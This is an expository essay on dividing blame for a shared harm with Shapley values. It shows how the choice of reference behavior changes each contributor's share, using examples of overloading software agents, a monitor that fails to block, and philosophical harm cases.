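# Choosing the reference behavior when dividing blame for a shared harm

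## How a harm game divides blame, and what the reference behavior decides

Blame allocation is the problem of dividing responsibility for one harm among the people, organisations or machines whose conduct helped cause it. Courts face it when a claimant sues more than one defendant, and researchers also study it in systems of interacting AI agents. One family of methods comes from cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what groups of players can produce together and how they might split the result. Its best-known splitting rule is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953.

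The rule needs a number for every possible group of contributors, representing the harm that group adds. Much of the work of finding these numbers is ordinary fact-finding. But the harm a group adds is measured against what would have happened had its members behaved differently, and someone has to choose which different behavior to compare against, because evidence about the event can't settle it. The chosen behavior is called the reference behavior, and changing it can move all of the blame from one contributor to another even though the facts of the event stay the same.

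### From a harm to a game

A contributor is any person, organisation or AI agent whose conduct may have affected the harm. The list a records the actual conduct of all the contributors, with one entry for each. The harm function, H, takes a complete list of conduct, real or hypothetical, and returns the size of the harm that would follow, measured in money, injuries, hours of outage or the probability of an accident. So H(a) is the harm that occurred.

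Suppose a computing service can handle 100 units of load, and the harm is the amount of load above that. Three software agents, A, B and C, send 60, 50 and 20 units. The total load is 130, so the harm is 30. In symbols, H(x) = max(0, x_A + x_B + x_C − 100), and H(a) = 30 for a = (60, 50, 20).

H is a causal model, so it must predict the harm for combinations that nobody observed, such as A and C without B. This is easy for the overloaded service, where we add up the loads and subtract 100. For a hospital or a chain of language-model calls, it may be the hardest part of the exercise. Even if everyone involved agrees on H, that doesn't settle how to divide the blame.

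A coalition, written S, is any group of contributors who, in the model, act as they actually did. Its members need not have known of one another. In the coalition of A and B, A sends 60 and B sends 50. To calculate the harm they add, H also needs an amount for C, which the coalition doesn't specify. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, faced this problem when they defined degrees of responsibility for agents whose actions have uncertain results. They point out that once a coalition leaves some agents out, the strategies of those agents are undefined. They assume that the outsiders do whatever makes the bad outcome least likely, but many other assumptions are possible.

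A harm game closes it with a reference behavior r, again one entry per contributor: the conduct that the model gives a contributor when it counts as not taking part. The value of a coalition is then

v(S) = H(actual conduct of S, reference conduct of the rest) − H(r).

The value of a coalition S is the harm that occurs when its members act as they actually did and everyone else follows the reference behavior, minus the harm that occurs when everyone follows the reference. The subtraction gives the empty coalition a value of zero, as the usual definition of a cooperative game requires. The full set of contributors, N, has the value H(a) − H(r).

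### Averaging over orders

For now, the reference is absence, so anyone outside the coalition sends nothing. None of the three agents exceeds the capacity alone, so each has a value of 0. A and B together send 110, so their value is 10. A and C together send 80, and B and C together send 70, so neither pair does harm. All three together have a value of 30.

The amount A adds to the harm of 30 depends on the order in which we switch the contributors. Switching a contributor means replacing its reference behavior with its actual conduct in the model, or the reverse. If we start with nobody sending and switch A first, the harm stays at 0. If we switch A after B and C, the harm rises from 0 to 30. We have no better reason to treat one figure as A's share than the other, so the Shapley value averages the amount A adds over all six possible orders. A adds nothing in three of them, 10 when it comes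 after B and before C, and 30 in the two orders where it comes last. These amounts total 70, so A's share is 70/6, or about 11.67.

These orders are a device for averaging and have nothing to do with who acted first in time. In general, for contributor i among n contributors, the Shapley value is

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every coalition S that does not include i. The difference v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) is i's marginal contribution to S, and the fraction in front of it is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With three contributors the fractions are 1/3 for joining nobody, 1/6 for joining each of the other two singly, and 1/3 for joining both. For A that makes

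1/3 × 0 + 1/6 × 10 + 1/6 × 0 + 1/3 × 30 = 11.67.

B comes to 11.67 as well. C adds harm only when it joins A and B, so it gets 1/3 × 20 = 6.67.

A and B get equal shares even though A sent 10 units more, because the Shapley value depends only on marginal contributions. When the reference behavior is absence, A adds exactly as much harm as B would to any coalition that either could join, so the extra 10 units make no difference. A split in proportion to load would give 13.85, 11.54 and 4.62.

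The case for this particular average rests on four axioms. *The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions* (2026) restates the classical theorem that exactly one rule satisfies efficiency, symmetry, linearity and the dummy property. Efficiency means that the shares add up to v(N). Symmetry means that contributors who add the same amount to every coalition get the same share. Linearity means that a contributor's share in the sum of two games is the sum of their shares in each game. The dummy property means that a contributor who never adds anything gets nothing.

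Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, applied this style of reasoning to blame. They first define a group's blameworthiness as how much its members could have lowered the probability of the outcome by coordinating on an alternative, reduced to account for the cost of coordinating. To divide the group's blame among individuals, they require efficiency, symmetry and strong monotonicity, which says that a person who adds at least as much to every group's blame in one scenario as in another must receive at least as much blame in the first scenario. Young proved in 1985 that only the Shapley value meets all three conditions. They note that this method of division does not depend on their definition of group blame, so it works equally well on v(S).

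Not everyone would accept efficiency. Friedenberg and Halpern mention a 1968 argument by Cooper, who compared a guilty group to a stew, whose flavour comes from the way the ingredients combine and can't be divided among them. On that view, some of the group's blame never reaches the individuals. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, raise a different worry, about incentives. They show that an agent can switch to conduct that serves the group at least as well, with everyone else's conduct fixed, and still receive a larger Shapley share. This can happen because the Shapley value averages over situations that never arose, and conduct that helps given what the others actually did may do damage in those situations. Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2022), in *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity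 analysis*, quote Shapley's own remark that the equal weighting of orders reflects "ignorance or disregard of the social organization of the players".

Other averages have problems too. The closely related Banzhaf index, which weights all coalitions equally, distributes only 25 of the 30 units of harm in the example, and Triantafyllou and colleagues find that it can also distribute too much. More importantly, every rule of this kind is calculated from v, and so depends on a reference.

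### Four references for one overload

Suppose the service operator's records show that on ordinary days A sends 60 units, B sends 20 and C sends 20. Suppose also that the service agreement sets quotas of 30, 50 and 20, and that the contract names a standard substitute, a stock program that sends 40 units in place of any agent it replaces. Ordinary behavior, the quotas, the substitute and absence are then four candidates for r. The table uses the same H and the same actual conduct for all four.

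| Reference behavior | r for A, B, C | Residual harm H(r) | Total to be divided H(a) − H(r) | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absence | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 30 | 11.67 | 11.67 | 6.67 |
| Usual load | 60, 20, 20 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Quota | 30, 50, 20 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Substitute | 40, 40, 40 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 10 | −20 |

(The shares in the absence row add up to 30 before rounding.)

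The usual loads add up to exactly 100, so an ordinary day has no overload, and B is the only agent that departed from its habits. A coalition has a value of 30 if it includes B and 0 otherwise, so B gets all the blame. The quotas also add up to 100, but A is the only agent that exceeded its quota, by 30, and B's 50 units are what the agreement allowed. A therefore gets all the blame. With the substitute, the load is at least 100 in every combination, and each agent's share is its own load minus 40.

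Depending on the reference, B is to blame for all of the harm, none of it, or somewhat more than a third of it, even though nobody has disputed the measurements. There are arguments for and against each of the four references, and the axioms don't determine which one to use.

Researchers who explain the predictions of machine-learning models have already faced this problem. Their players are the inputs to a model (income, age, number of open accounts), they divide the model's output among those inputs, and an absent input needs a value just as an absent contributor needs a reference behavior. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, give almost the same formula as the harm game, with a predictive model in place of H. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call the same construction Baseline Shapley. They object that people defend a set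 of shares by citing the uniqueness theorem, which applies only after someone has built v. Different ways of building v give very different results, each of which can be called the Shapley value.

In a toy example from Merrick and Taly, a rule recommends hiring a mover only if the applicant is male and a good lifter. An applicant who is both gets a recommendation score of 1. If the references come from the actual pool of applicants, of whom 90 percent are men and half are good lifters, being male gets 0.05 of the credit and lifting gets 0.45. If the references come evenly from all possible combinations, each gets 0.375. The rule treats the two inputs identically, but being male gets little credit against the real pool because nearly everyone in it is male.

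That field has no neutral reference to recommend either. According to *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), the choice of reference heavily influences the shares, and it can be unclear how to make it. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) adds that a neutral point rarely exists in tabular data. Merrick and Taly advise treating the reference as part of the question instead of looking for a neutral one. "Why did this loan application score badly?" becomes "why did it score badly compared with the applications that succeeded?" Likewise, if the question is why the service overloaded compared with an ordinary day, the correct answer is B. If the comparison is with a day on which everyone kept to quota, the correct answer is A.

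The analogy holds only for the arithmetic. An analyst explaining a prediction can offer several contrasts and let the reader use whichever is helpful. Someone allocating blame usually has to act on one contrast, and the contributor assigned the 30 is entitled to ask why it was the right one.

### What the reference fixes

In any single order of switching, each step starts from the level of harm at which the previous step ended, so the contributions add up to the final level minus the starting level, H(a) − H(r). Averaging over the orders leaves this sum unchanged, so it is the total to be divided among the agents. The rest of the harm, H(r), is residual harm, which is not assigned to any agent. Three of the references in the table have no residual harm. Under the substitute, 20 of the 30 units of overload are residual because three stock programs would have caused that much anyway, and the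 agents answer for a net 10.

Mu and Najib give a probabilistic version of the same idea. Two vehicles approach a snowy junction and neither brakes, so they are certain to crash. Had both braked, the first would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6, and they would have collided only if both failed, with probability 0.12. Not braking therefore raised the crash probability by 0.88, which Mu and Najib call the attributable value. Braking is each vehicle's best alternative whatever the other does, so Mu and Najib's rule about outsiders amounts here to a fixed reference of braking. The crash probability rises from 0.12 to 0.6 if only the first vehicle doesn't brake, and to 0.2 if only the second doesn't. The 0.88 is divided into 0.64 for the first vehicle and 0.24 for the second. The first vehicle gets more of the blame because it has better grip, so its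 braking would have done more to prevent the crash.

The reference can be worse than what happened. If the substitute sent 50 units instead of 40, the harm under the reference would be 50 and the total to be divided would be −20. The shares would be 10 for A, 0 for B and −30 for C. The three agents together would then get negative blame for a real overload of 30. So the choice of r determines whether there is any net blame to divide, as well as who gets it.

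A contributor whose actual conduct equals its reference gets a zero share of the blame. Switching it from one to the other changes nothing in the model, so its marginal contribution to every coalition is zero, and so is the average. This is why A and C get zero in the usual-load row, and B and C in the quota row. Sundararajan and Najmi use this property deliberately in explaining why a bank refused someone a loan. The applicant can get a diploma but cannot get younger, so they suggest a reference that matches the applicant's real age. Age then receives no share, and the explanation attributes the refusal to things the applicant could change. In a dispute about blame, whoever sets a contributor's reference equal to its conduct guarantees it a zero share before the calculation starts, even though the zero will look like a finding.

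Shares can also be negative. Under the substitute, C's share is −20 because C sent 20 units where the stock program would have sent 40, which reduced the overload by 20 units. No share is negative when the game is monotone, meaning that adding a contributor to a coalition never lowers the coalition's value. Herin and colleagues note that monotonicity rules out negative shares under every rule that averages over orders, and Friedenberg and Halpern require group blame to be monotone, so individual blame is never negative. In the load example, the game is monotone whenever no agent's reference load exceeds its actual load. Using absence as the reference guarantees monotonicity in this example but not in every game, because an agent that filtered out other agents' traffic would still have a negative share.

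Percentages of blame can mislead when some agents' Shapley values are positive and others are negative. *Who is Responsible?* (2024), which concerns safety violations among interacting machines, divides each agent's Shapley value by the sum of all the values to get a "degree of responsibility." The values there all have the same sign, so the degrees lie between 0 and 1. The same division applied to the substitute row would hold A 200 percent responsible, B 100 percent, and C minus 200 percent.

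The consequence people are most likely to miss is that, when contributions interact, changing one contributor's reference changes the others' shares. Suppose the reference is absence for A and B, but C's reference is its usual 20 units instead of zero. C's share drops to zero because C matches its reference. A's and B's shares rise from 11.67 to 15 each, even though their references are the same as before. C's 20 units are now part of the background, so A and B together push the load 30 over capacity instead of 10, and they split the whole 30. A and B therefore have a stake in what counts as C's normal conduct, and a fair procedure would let them argue about it.

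One agent's share can depend on another's reference only if their actions interact in H. If H were a sum of separate terms, h_A(x_A) + h_B(x_B) + h_C(x_C), A's marginal contribution would be h_A(a_A) − h_A(r_A) in every coalition, so A's share would equal that amount whatever the references for B and C. The substitute row behaves this way because the load never falls below capacity. Lowering C's reference there from 40 to 20 raises C's share from −20 to 0 and the total to be divided from 10 to 30, while A's share stays at 20 and B's at 10.

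Some changes of reference leave the shares unchanged. Suppose B's and C's references are zero and A's rises from 0 to 30. B and C, together with A's 30 units, now reach exactly 100, which is still not an overload, so every coalition keeps its value. *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value* (2008) notes that marginal contributions completely determine the shares, so the shares stay the same, and it doesn't matter here whether A's proper baseline is 0 or 30. If A's reference rises to 40, however, B and C exceed the capacity by 10 even when A stays at its reference. A's share falls to 8.33, while B's rises to 13.33 and C's to 8.33. It is worth checking whether the harm function has a threshold nearby before defending a precise reference.

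### Adding conduct, removing it, and testing one at a time

All the calculations above start from the reference behavior and add actual conduct. Many people would find it more natural to start from what happened and ask how much of the harm would have disappeared if A had behaved differently. This approach gives what cooperative game theorists call the dual game. Its value for a coalition S is w(S) = v(N) − v(N without S). In a harm game, this is the harm that disappears when the members of S return to their reference behavior and everyone else acts as they actually did.

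With absence as the reference, the dual looks nothing like the original. Take away A's load and the whole overload of 30 vanishes. The same goes for B. Take away C and 20 of it vanishes. Any pair removes 30. Where the single agents had values of 0, 0 and 0, they now have 30, 30 and 20. Yet the Shapley value for A is

1/3 × 30 + 1/6 × 0 + 1/6 × 10 + 1/3 × 0 = 11.67,

and B and C come out as before too.

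Shapley shares are the same whether we add people or remove them. If A joins after some group P, A adds v(P with A) − v(P). If we then remove people in the reverse order, everyone who joined after A leaves before A does, so only P and A remain when A leaves, and removing A takes away the same amount. Every order is the reverse of another order, and the Shapley value weights all orders equally, so the two averages agree. Herin and colleagues stress that this is peculiar to the Shapley value and fails for other rules that average over orders. It also fails for a single fixed order. For example, A, B and C might contribute 0, 10 and 20 when added in that order, but take away 30, 0 and 0 when removed in that order.

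Testing each contributor only once produces blame that doesn't add up to the harm. Removing one agent at a time gives 30, 30 and 20, or 80 units of blame for 30 units of harm, while adding one agent at a time gives 0 for each.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) addresses this problem in debugging language-model agents, where the players are the successive steps of one run and the harm is the probability of a bad result. The reference for a step is a fresh draw, in which the same model decides again from the same point. Suppose a run fails only if two steps both go wrong. If the tester redraws one step while holding the other at its bad action, each step looks fully responsible, and the effects add up to about 2. If the tester redraws the other step as well, each looks irrelevant, and the effects add up to about 0. The Shapley value assigns each step half the blame.

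Shah checked the method on a small synthetic model with a known answer. The method assigned blame of 0.44 and 0.45 to the two steps at fault, and roughly zero to a third step that was not at fault. The sum is 0.909, close to the exact value of 0.91. It falls short of 1 because the redrawn steps can both go wrong again, with probability 0.09, which is again residual harm. The evidence comes from one author's synthetic tests, but the pattern follows from arithmetic alone.

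Triantafyllou and colleagues find that blaming each agent for the improvement it could have made alone, with all the others' behavior fixed, can assign too much or too little blame. The total can exceed the group's whole shortfall, or be very small when improvement needs coordination.

An extreme case of too little blame is an example from Friedenberg and Halpern. A hundred fishermen live by a lake, the fish die out if at least ten of them overfish, and all hundred do. Restrain any one of them and the fish still die. Start from restraint and let one fisherman overfish, and the fish survive. Each therefore scores zero in both directions, although the fishermen as a group plainly destroyed the stock. In a harm game with restraint as the reference, symmetry and efficiency are enough to fix the answer without any calculation: one hundredth of the loss each. (Friedenberg and Halpern's own figure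 would also depend on how costly it was for the fishermen to coordinate.)

Single tests agree with the Shapley shares when contributions do not interact, or when only one contributor departs from its reference. In the table, they agree in the usual-load, quota and substitute rows and disagree only in the absence row. Under the substitute reference, for example, removing A, B and C one at a time gives 20, 10 and −20, matching the listed shares. If the single-test results do not add up to H(a) − H(r), the contributions interact under that reference, and at least one contributor's share depends on another's reference.

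The single figures are also useful on their own, though adding them together is a mistake. Blocking either A or B alone would have prevented the entire overload, and an operator with time to block only one agent would want to know that.

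## Absence as the reference

In the overload example, absence meant sending no load. The agent's load would have been zero whether the agent had never been built, had gone offline that morning, or was online and idle. In other settings, these kinds of absence can give very different results.

### Never there, gone, or doing nothing

Suppose a plumbing firm fitted a pump in a cellar last year. Today its plumber comes to repair a leak, cuts the wrong pipe and causes damage of 10, the only water damage since the pump went in. If the firm had never existed, there would have been no pump, and heavy spring rain would have done damage of 30, so by this comparison the firm added −20. If the firm had turned down today's job, a competitor would have repaired the leak and the cellar would have stayed dry, so the firm added 10. If the plumber had come and stood idle, the leak would have done damage of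 4, so the firm added 6.

Anyone who proposes "absence" as the reference has to say whether the contributor never existed, left before the event, or stayed and did nothing. If it never existed, none of its earlier effects happened, so we have to reconstruct a long stretch of history that nobody observed. If it left before the event, its earlier effects remain, but someone else may take its place. If it stayed and did nothing, its presence may keep a replacement away. Some AI agents have no passive state, because issuing no command also has effects.

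### The but-for test

Absence is appealing partly because it resembles the but-for test that lawyers already use, in which a court asks whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, state the test for causal models, in which variables stand for events and equations describe how they affect one another. A variable X having the value x rather than x′ is a but-for cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened had X been x′. In a harm game, applying the test means removing one contributor while the others act as they actually did.

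The test needs a value for x′ but does not supply one. "But for the defendant" suggests that x′ is absence, while "but for the defendant's carelessness" suggests that x′ is careful conduct. Absence is easier to specify because nobody has to decide what care required. Two parties who disagree about a contributor's duties may still agree about what would have happened without that contributor.

Absence is also the right comparison when the question is whether something should have been there at all. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, consider a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60 percent of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom survive anyway. Another cures 80 percent and kills the other 20 percent. Both have an 80 percent survival rate, so that rate alone can't distinguish them. Compared with no treatment, the first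 harms nobody, but half of the patients killed by the second would have survived without it, so it harms 10 percent of all patients.

The same comparison suits an organisation asking whether it should have deployed an AI agent. Here absence means never having deployed the agent, so the model has to include whatever would have done the work instead, such as a clerk or an older program. Comparing the agent with an idle copy of itself would not answer the organisation's question. Absence is also a poor comparison when everyone agrees that the agent should have been deployed but thinks it did its job badly. Richens and colleagues suggest comparing a medicine with a placebo, but comparing a negligent medical decision with standard clinical policy.

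### "Had the act not been performed"

Philosophers have argued about the same choice in different terms. On the counterfactual comparative account of harm, an event harms a person if and only if she would have been better off had it not occurred. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, gives a more exact version, in which an event is harmful overall for someone if she is better off in the closest possible world where it doesn't occur than she is as a result of it. That world is the imagined situation without the event that otherwise differs least from the real one.

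The phrase "had it not occurred" leaves open what the agent would have done instead. *Some Acts Really Harm* (Eggleston 2025) discusses three readings that the philosopher Alastair Norcross distinguished and rejected: the agent is inactive, the agent is absent from the scene, or the agent does whatever it does in the closest possible world. The closest-world reading gives odd results for violent people. In Norcross's example, the basketball coach Bobby Knight chokes a woman, and only his anger-management classes have kept him from doing something worse. In the closest world where he doesn't choke her, he assaults her more severely, so on this reading the choking benefits her. Eggleston agrees with Norcross that this can't be right, since a worse temper should not make a person's violence less harmful.

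To test the other readings, Norcross imagines a scientist who has set up a machine to torture a victim. A passer-by can press any button from 0 to 99. Button 0 means no pain, each higher number means slightly more, and pressing nothing means the worst pain of all. She presses 99. If the numbers measure the pain and pressing nothing counts as 100, she has reduced the pain by 1 compared with doing nothing. Norcross thinks it absurd to say that she benefited the victim, when she could have spared him all the pain with no more effort. Eggleston accepts that she benefited him, and says that we can condemn her choice as monstrous and still describe the pain as slightly less than it was going to be.

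He supports this with a reversed case, in which a man is about to enjoy extreme pleasure and a visitor presses a button that reduces it slightly. She harms him, even though another button would have removed all of it. He also adds buttons 100 to 110 to the original machine, some of them worse than doing nothing, and argues that the extra options shouldn't change whether pressing 99 was a harm. Inactivity and absence both pass this test, since neither depends on how many other options the agent had.

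In a harm game, however, the −1 affects how blame is divided. Suppose the scientist is also a contributor, with never having built the machine as his reference. His machine alone produces pain of 100, the passer-by's pressing 99 without a machine produces none, and together they produce 99. If her reference is inactivity, the Shapley shares are 99.5 for him and −0.5 for her, so she gets a small credit for choosing nearly the worst option available. If her reference is pressing 0, each gets 49.5. Eggleston reasonably distinguishes benefiting someone from deserving praise for it, but blame shares must also preserve that distinction, and a negative share does not.

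Using inactivity and absence as references can also give contradictory results. In an example from Norcross's *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance* (2025), a second person is nearby and wanders off only because they see someone at the controls. Had the passer-by not been there, this person would have taken over and pressed 0. The passer-by still adds −1 compared with inactivity, but she adds 99 compared with absence. Norcross points out that Eggleston can't be right about both readings.

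Norcross holds that an act harms someone if it leaves them worse off than the appropriate alternative would have, and that the conversation determines which alternative is appropriate. He imagines his father leaving him half an estate. Without a will he would have inherited all of it, and as an undutiful son he deserved none of it. The will counts as harming him when the conversation is about the investments he had planned to make with the full inheritance, and as benefiting him when it is about what he deserved. Eggleston objects that people who know all the facts about an act and its effects shouldn't also need to know who was discussing it, and in what context, to say whether it was harmful. Norcross answers that words such as "polite" already work this way.

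Klocksiem (2012), in *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm*, defends the counterfactual comparative account by arguing from the way counterfactuals depend on context. But Carlson, in *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit*, argues that neither context nor explicit contrasts solve the account's problems. Either way, context is of limited help in dividing blame, because the parties to a dispute often have different alternatives in mind.

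In *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, Immerman tries to settle on one alternative for all cases. He proposes that an act harms someone if it leaves them worse off than if the agent had done nothing to them. In that alternative, the agent may still be doing other things, even things that bother other people. Immerman wants a comparison that holds outside factors constant, is neutral between helping and hurting, and doesn't depend on what the agent was obliged to do. This is probably the best case for the passive kind of absence. It also accounts for Knight, whose victim would have been better off if he had left her alone.

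### Essential participants

Absence can't serve as the reference when the harm is undefined without the contributor. Suppose a carrier delivers goods three days late, and H counts the days of delay. If nobody carried the goods, there would be no delivery, so H would have no value. Without that value, we can't calculate any of the Shapley shares.

We could repair H by measuring the delay in money. Say each day without the goods costs the customer 2, and never receiving them costs 40. The late delivery then costs 6, and the carrier has added 6 − 40 = −34. The arithmetic works, but it credits the carrier with making the delivery and leaves out the customer's complaint that it was late. A customer who makes that complaint assumes that the carrier should have been there and on time.

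Sometimes the missing participant is the victim. Gardner (2014) describes Barbara, who selects an embryo for poor health, which becomes her child Billy. If she had chosen otherwise, Billy would never have existed. His life is worth living, so he seems no worse off than he would have been, and on the counterfactual account he has not been harmed. Calculating the harm to Billy requires a value for the case in which he doesn't exist, and there is no obvious value to use.

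Courts have faced this problem in "wrongful life" suits, brought on behalf of children born with serious impairments because of someone's earlier negligence. *Wrongful Life and the Counterfactual Element in Harming* (Feinberg, 1986) discusses a child who lived for four years and would not have been conceived if the testing laboratory had done its work properly. It also discusses an argument that her disease deprived her of the other 72.6 years of an average life, but she would not have lived those years with or without the laboratory's error.

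Feinberg also considers Wayne Sumner's suggestion that, in such cases, we compare the child with the healthier child the mother would otherwise have had. This comparison provides a number for the calculation, but Feinberg admits that it departs sharply from what we normally mean by harming someone. The mother can object that a different child's life has no bearing on whether she harmed this one.

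### Innocent participants

Using absence as the reference also assigns blame to people who took part innocently. Suppose a driver runs a red light and injures a pedestrian who is crossing lawfully, and the harm is 12. If either were absent, there would be no collision. Neither adds any harm alone and together they add 12, so each is assigned 6, which is half of the blame, even though the pedestrian did nothing wrong.

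Listing more contributors makes this worse. If the driver was on the road only because a dispatcher sent him, the dispatcher was also necessary, and all three get 4. If a harm needs all n contributors, each gets 1/n of it. The driver's lawyer could therefore reduce the driver's share by naming more people whose ordinary, lawful conduct was necessary for the accident.

Defenders of a passive baseline would reply that harming someone need not be wrong. Immerman describes a parent who throws a rock at a dog that is about to attack a toddler. The parent harms the dog but is obliged to do so. This is a sensible use of "harm," but it means the figures can't serve as shares of blame until someone also considers what each contributor was entitled to do.

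### The monitor that let it pass

The opposite problem arises when a contributor should have acted and didn't. Suppose an agent, A, releases something that would do harm of 10, and a monitor, M, could block all of it but doesn't. The harm would be 0 if A didn't release it or M blocked it. The table gives the shares under three references.

| Reference for A and M | Value of A alone | Value of M alone | Value of both | Share of A | Share of M |
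|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both absent | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| A does not release, M blocks | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| A releases, M blocks | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

An absent monitor blocks nothing, and neither did M. M therefore matches its reference and gets zero, and A gets the whole 10. If the reference is instead that A doesn't release and M blocks, the harm occurs only when both depart from it. M's blocking would have stopped A's release, and without a release there would have been nothing to block. A and M therefore get 5 each.

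The last row fits a case where A was permitted to make the release and M should have blocked it. For example, A might be a factory allowed to discharge waste into a channel because M, a treatment plant downstream, is supposed to clean it. A then matches its reference, so M gets all 10. The total is 10 in every row, so checking that the shares add up won't reveal a mistake.

M's share of zero also depends on what we mean by its absence. Suppose the operator would have installed another monitor that worked if it had never installed M. Without M, the release would then have been blocked, so the shares are 5 and 5 again. But if M had been installed and stayed idle, nothing would have changed. A monitor that displaced a better one therefore looks blameless if we imagine it doing nothing, but not if we imagine it was never installed.

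When everyone fails to act, a passive reference assigns no blame to anyone. Whittle describes two people who can seal a chemical leak by pressing their emergency buttons at the same time. Both decide to do nothing, and there is an explosion. Their actual conduct matches the passive reference, so H(a) − H(r) is zero and the whole explosion is residual harm. If the reference is instead that both press, either one's failure is enough to cause the explosion, and they share the harm equally.

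Some philosophers accept that failures to act are not harms. Immerman says that neglecting a pet can be very wrong without harming it, because harming and failing to help are different. Beckers and colleagues instead allow that a failure to act can be a cause, for example when someone promises to water a neighbor's plants and doesn't.

How we describe the conduct can matter too. Hanna discusses Ben Bradley's case in which Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Bradley thinks that Batman merely fails to benefit Robin. Hanna replies that Batman's change of mind was an event, and that it harmed Robin if Batman would otherwise have given him the clubs. By the same reasoning, a monitor that began to block and then cancelled might be blamed for cancelling, while one that never began would get zero blame. It would be strange for M's blame to depend on whether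 its software had briefly started to do the right thing.

### Leaving fault for later

A defender of absence can reply to these objections that the harm game only needs to measure causal involvement, because a later step deals with fault. According to Hanna, Bradley holds that whether an act was permissible and what the agent intended affect only how blameworthy the agent is, not how much the victim has been harmed. A boulder that falls on someone harms them in the same way whether or not someone pushed it.

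This reply works fairly well for the pedestrian. The first step assigns 6 each to the driver and the pedestrian, and the second reduces the pedestrian's share to zero because he was crossing lawfully. Someone still has to decide whether the driver should take on the pedestrian's 6, but the first step has at least identified the right people to consider.

This approach works badly for the monitor. Suppose the later step multiplies each share by a number from 0 to 1 representing fault, and the first step gave A a share of 10 and M a share of 0. If A was permitted to make the release, its 10 is multiplied by 0. M was entirely at fault, but multiplying its share by 1 still gives 0. Nobody is blamed for any of the harm, even though M failed to do its job. If A was also entirely at fault, A is blamed for all 10 and M for none.

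The later step could instead give M a new share, but we would need a way to set its size. The natural way is to use the harm M would have prevented by blocking, given that A made the release, which is 10. But this compares M's conduct with blocking, the reference that the first step was supposed to avoid. So the reply works for removing blame from innocent participants, but assigning blame for a failure to act requires a second reference.

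There is still a case for 10 and 0. Immerman thinks that ignoring your niece at the beach while she drowns is terrible, but that drowning her yourself would be worse. Many people would likewise think it worse to release the harm than to fail to block it. Shares of 5 and 5 don't reflect that difference, because the Shapley value treats A and M alike once both departures are necessary. If both were at fault, someone who thinks A's conduct was worse must account for that separately.

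## Usual behavior as the reference

When usual behavior is the reference, the innocent pedestrian gets no blame. Suppose she crosses at that junction every morning, the dispatcher sends drivers out every morning, and the driver normally stops at red lights. She and the dispatcher match their references and get zero, so the driver gets all 12. His lawyer can't reduce that share by naming more people who did what they always do.

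Usual behavior is also a helpful reference where absence has no clear meaning. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* notes that shares measured against zero can be counterintuitive because the meaning of zero can be arbitrary. For example, 0 degrees Celsius and 0 degrees Fahrenheit are different settings for a cold store, and neither is equivalent to having no temperature controller. The controller's usual setting is in the logs. But "usual" could mean usual for this controller or for others like it, and over the last week or the last ten years.

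### Whose habits, and over what period

A contributor's own past is the right comparison for finding out what changed. In the overload example, B gets all 30 units on this comparison because only B changed its behavior. Suppose instead that agents doing the same work at other services usually send 30 units each, and we use 30 as the reference for all three. A's share rises from 0 to 23.33 because we no longer compare it with its own usual 60 units, and B's share falls from 30 to 13.33. C gets −6.67 because it sent 10 units less than its peers usually do.

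Using a contributor's own past as the reference can also be too harsh. B's 50 units were within its quota, and they count against it only because it used to send 20. If B's owner knows that B's record will become its reference, the owner also has a reason to make B send 50 units on quiet days, when the extra load does no harm. B's usual load would then be 50, and its share of today's overload would be zero.

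Comparing an agent with its peers avoids this problem, but the peers have to be comparable. If A sends 60 units because it serves twice as many customers as agents elsewhere, comparing it with those agents counts its extra work as excess. We could compare load per customer instead, but then someone has to decide that having more customers is an acceptable reason for a higher load.

We also have to decide whether to include badly behaved peers in the group. Merrick and Taly examined a loan application to which a model gave a default score of 0.28, high enough for rejection. All applicants averaged 0.14, and compared with them, the applicant's credit score, income and debt ratio each received a share of 0.00 after rounding. Accepted applicants averaged 0.05, and compared with them, the same inputs received shares of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. Likewise, if a peer group includes agents that regularly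 overload their services, overloading will look ordinary. Excluding those agents requires judging whose conduct is acceptable, so the reference no longer depends only on what is usual.

The reference period should match the conditions of the event. If load always peaks at the end of the month, the reference for a month-end overload should be other month-ends. But a narrow comparison leaves few observations. In *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers with Missing Structural Knowledge*, Okati, Garrido Mejia and colleagues (2024) estimate how rare an event is by counting the past observations that were at least as extreme. They point out that k observations limit the rarity score to log k. With twenty past month-ends, for example, we can't distinguish a one-in-a-thousand load from a one-in-twenty load. Going further back provides more data, but from a time when the service may have worked differently.

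### One typical action or a distribution

Once we have the records, we can reduce them to one typical action or keep the whole distribution, D. In the second case, we draw the reference R at random from D and average the harm over the draws:

v_D(S) = E[H(actual conduct of S, drawn conduct of the rest)] − E[H(R)],

where E means the average over draws of R. For any single draw r, this is the ordinary harm game with r as its reference, so v_D is the average of those games. Because the Shapley value is linear, it doesn't matter whether we average before or after applying it:

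φ_i(v_D) = E[φ_i(v_R)].

A contributor's share measured against the distribution is therefore the average of its shares measured against individual draws from it. Merrick and Taly prove this for model explanations, and Sundararajan and Najmi call the same construction Random Baseline Shapley.

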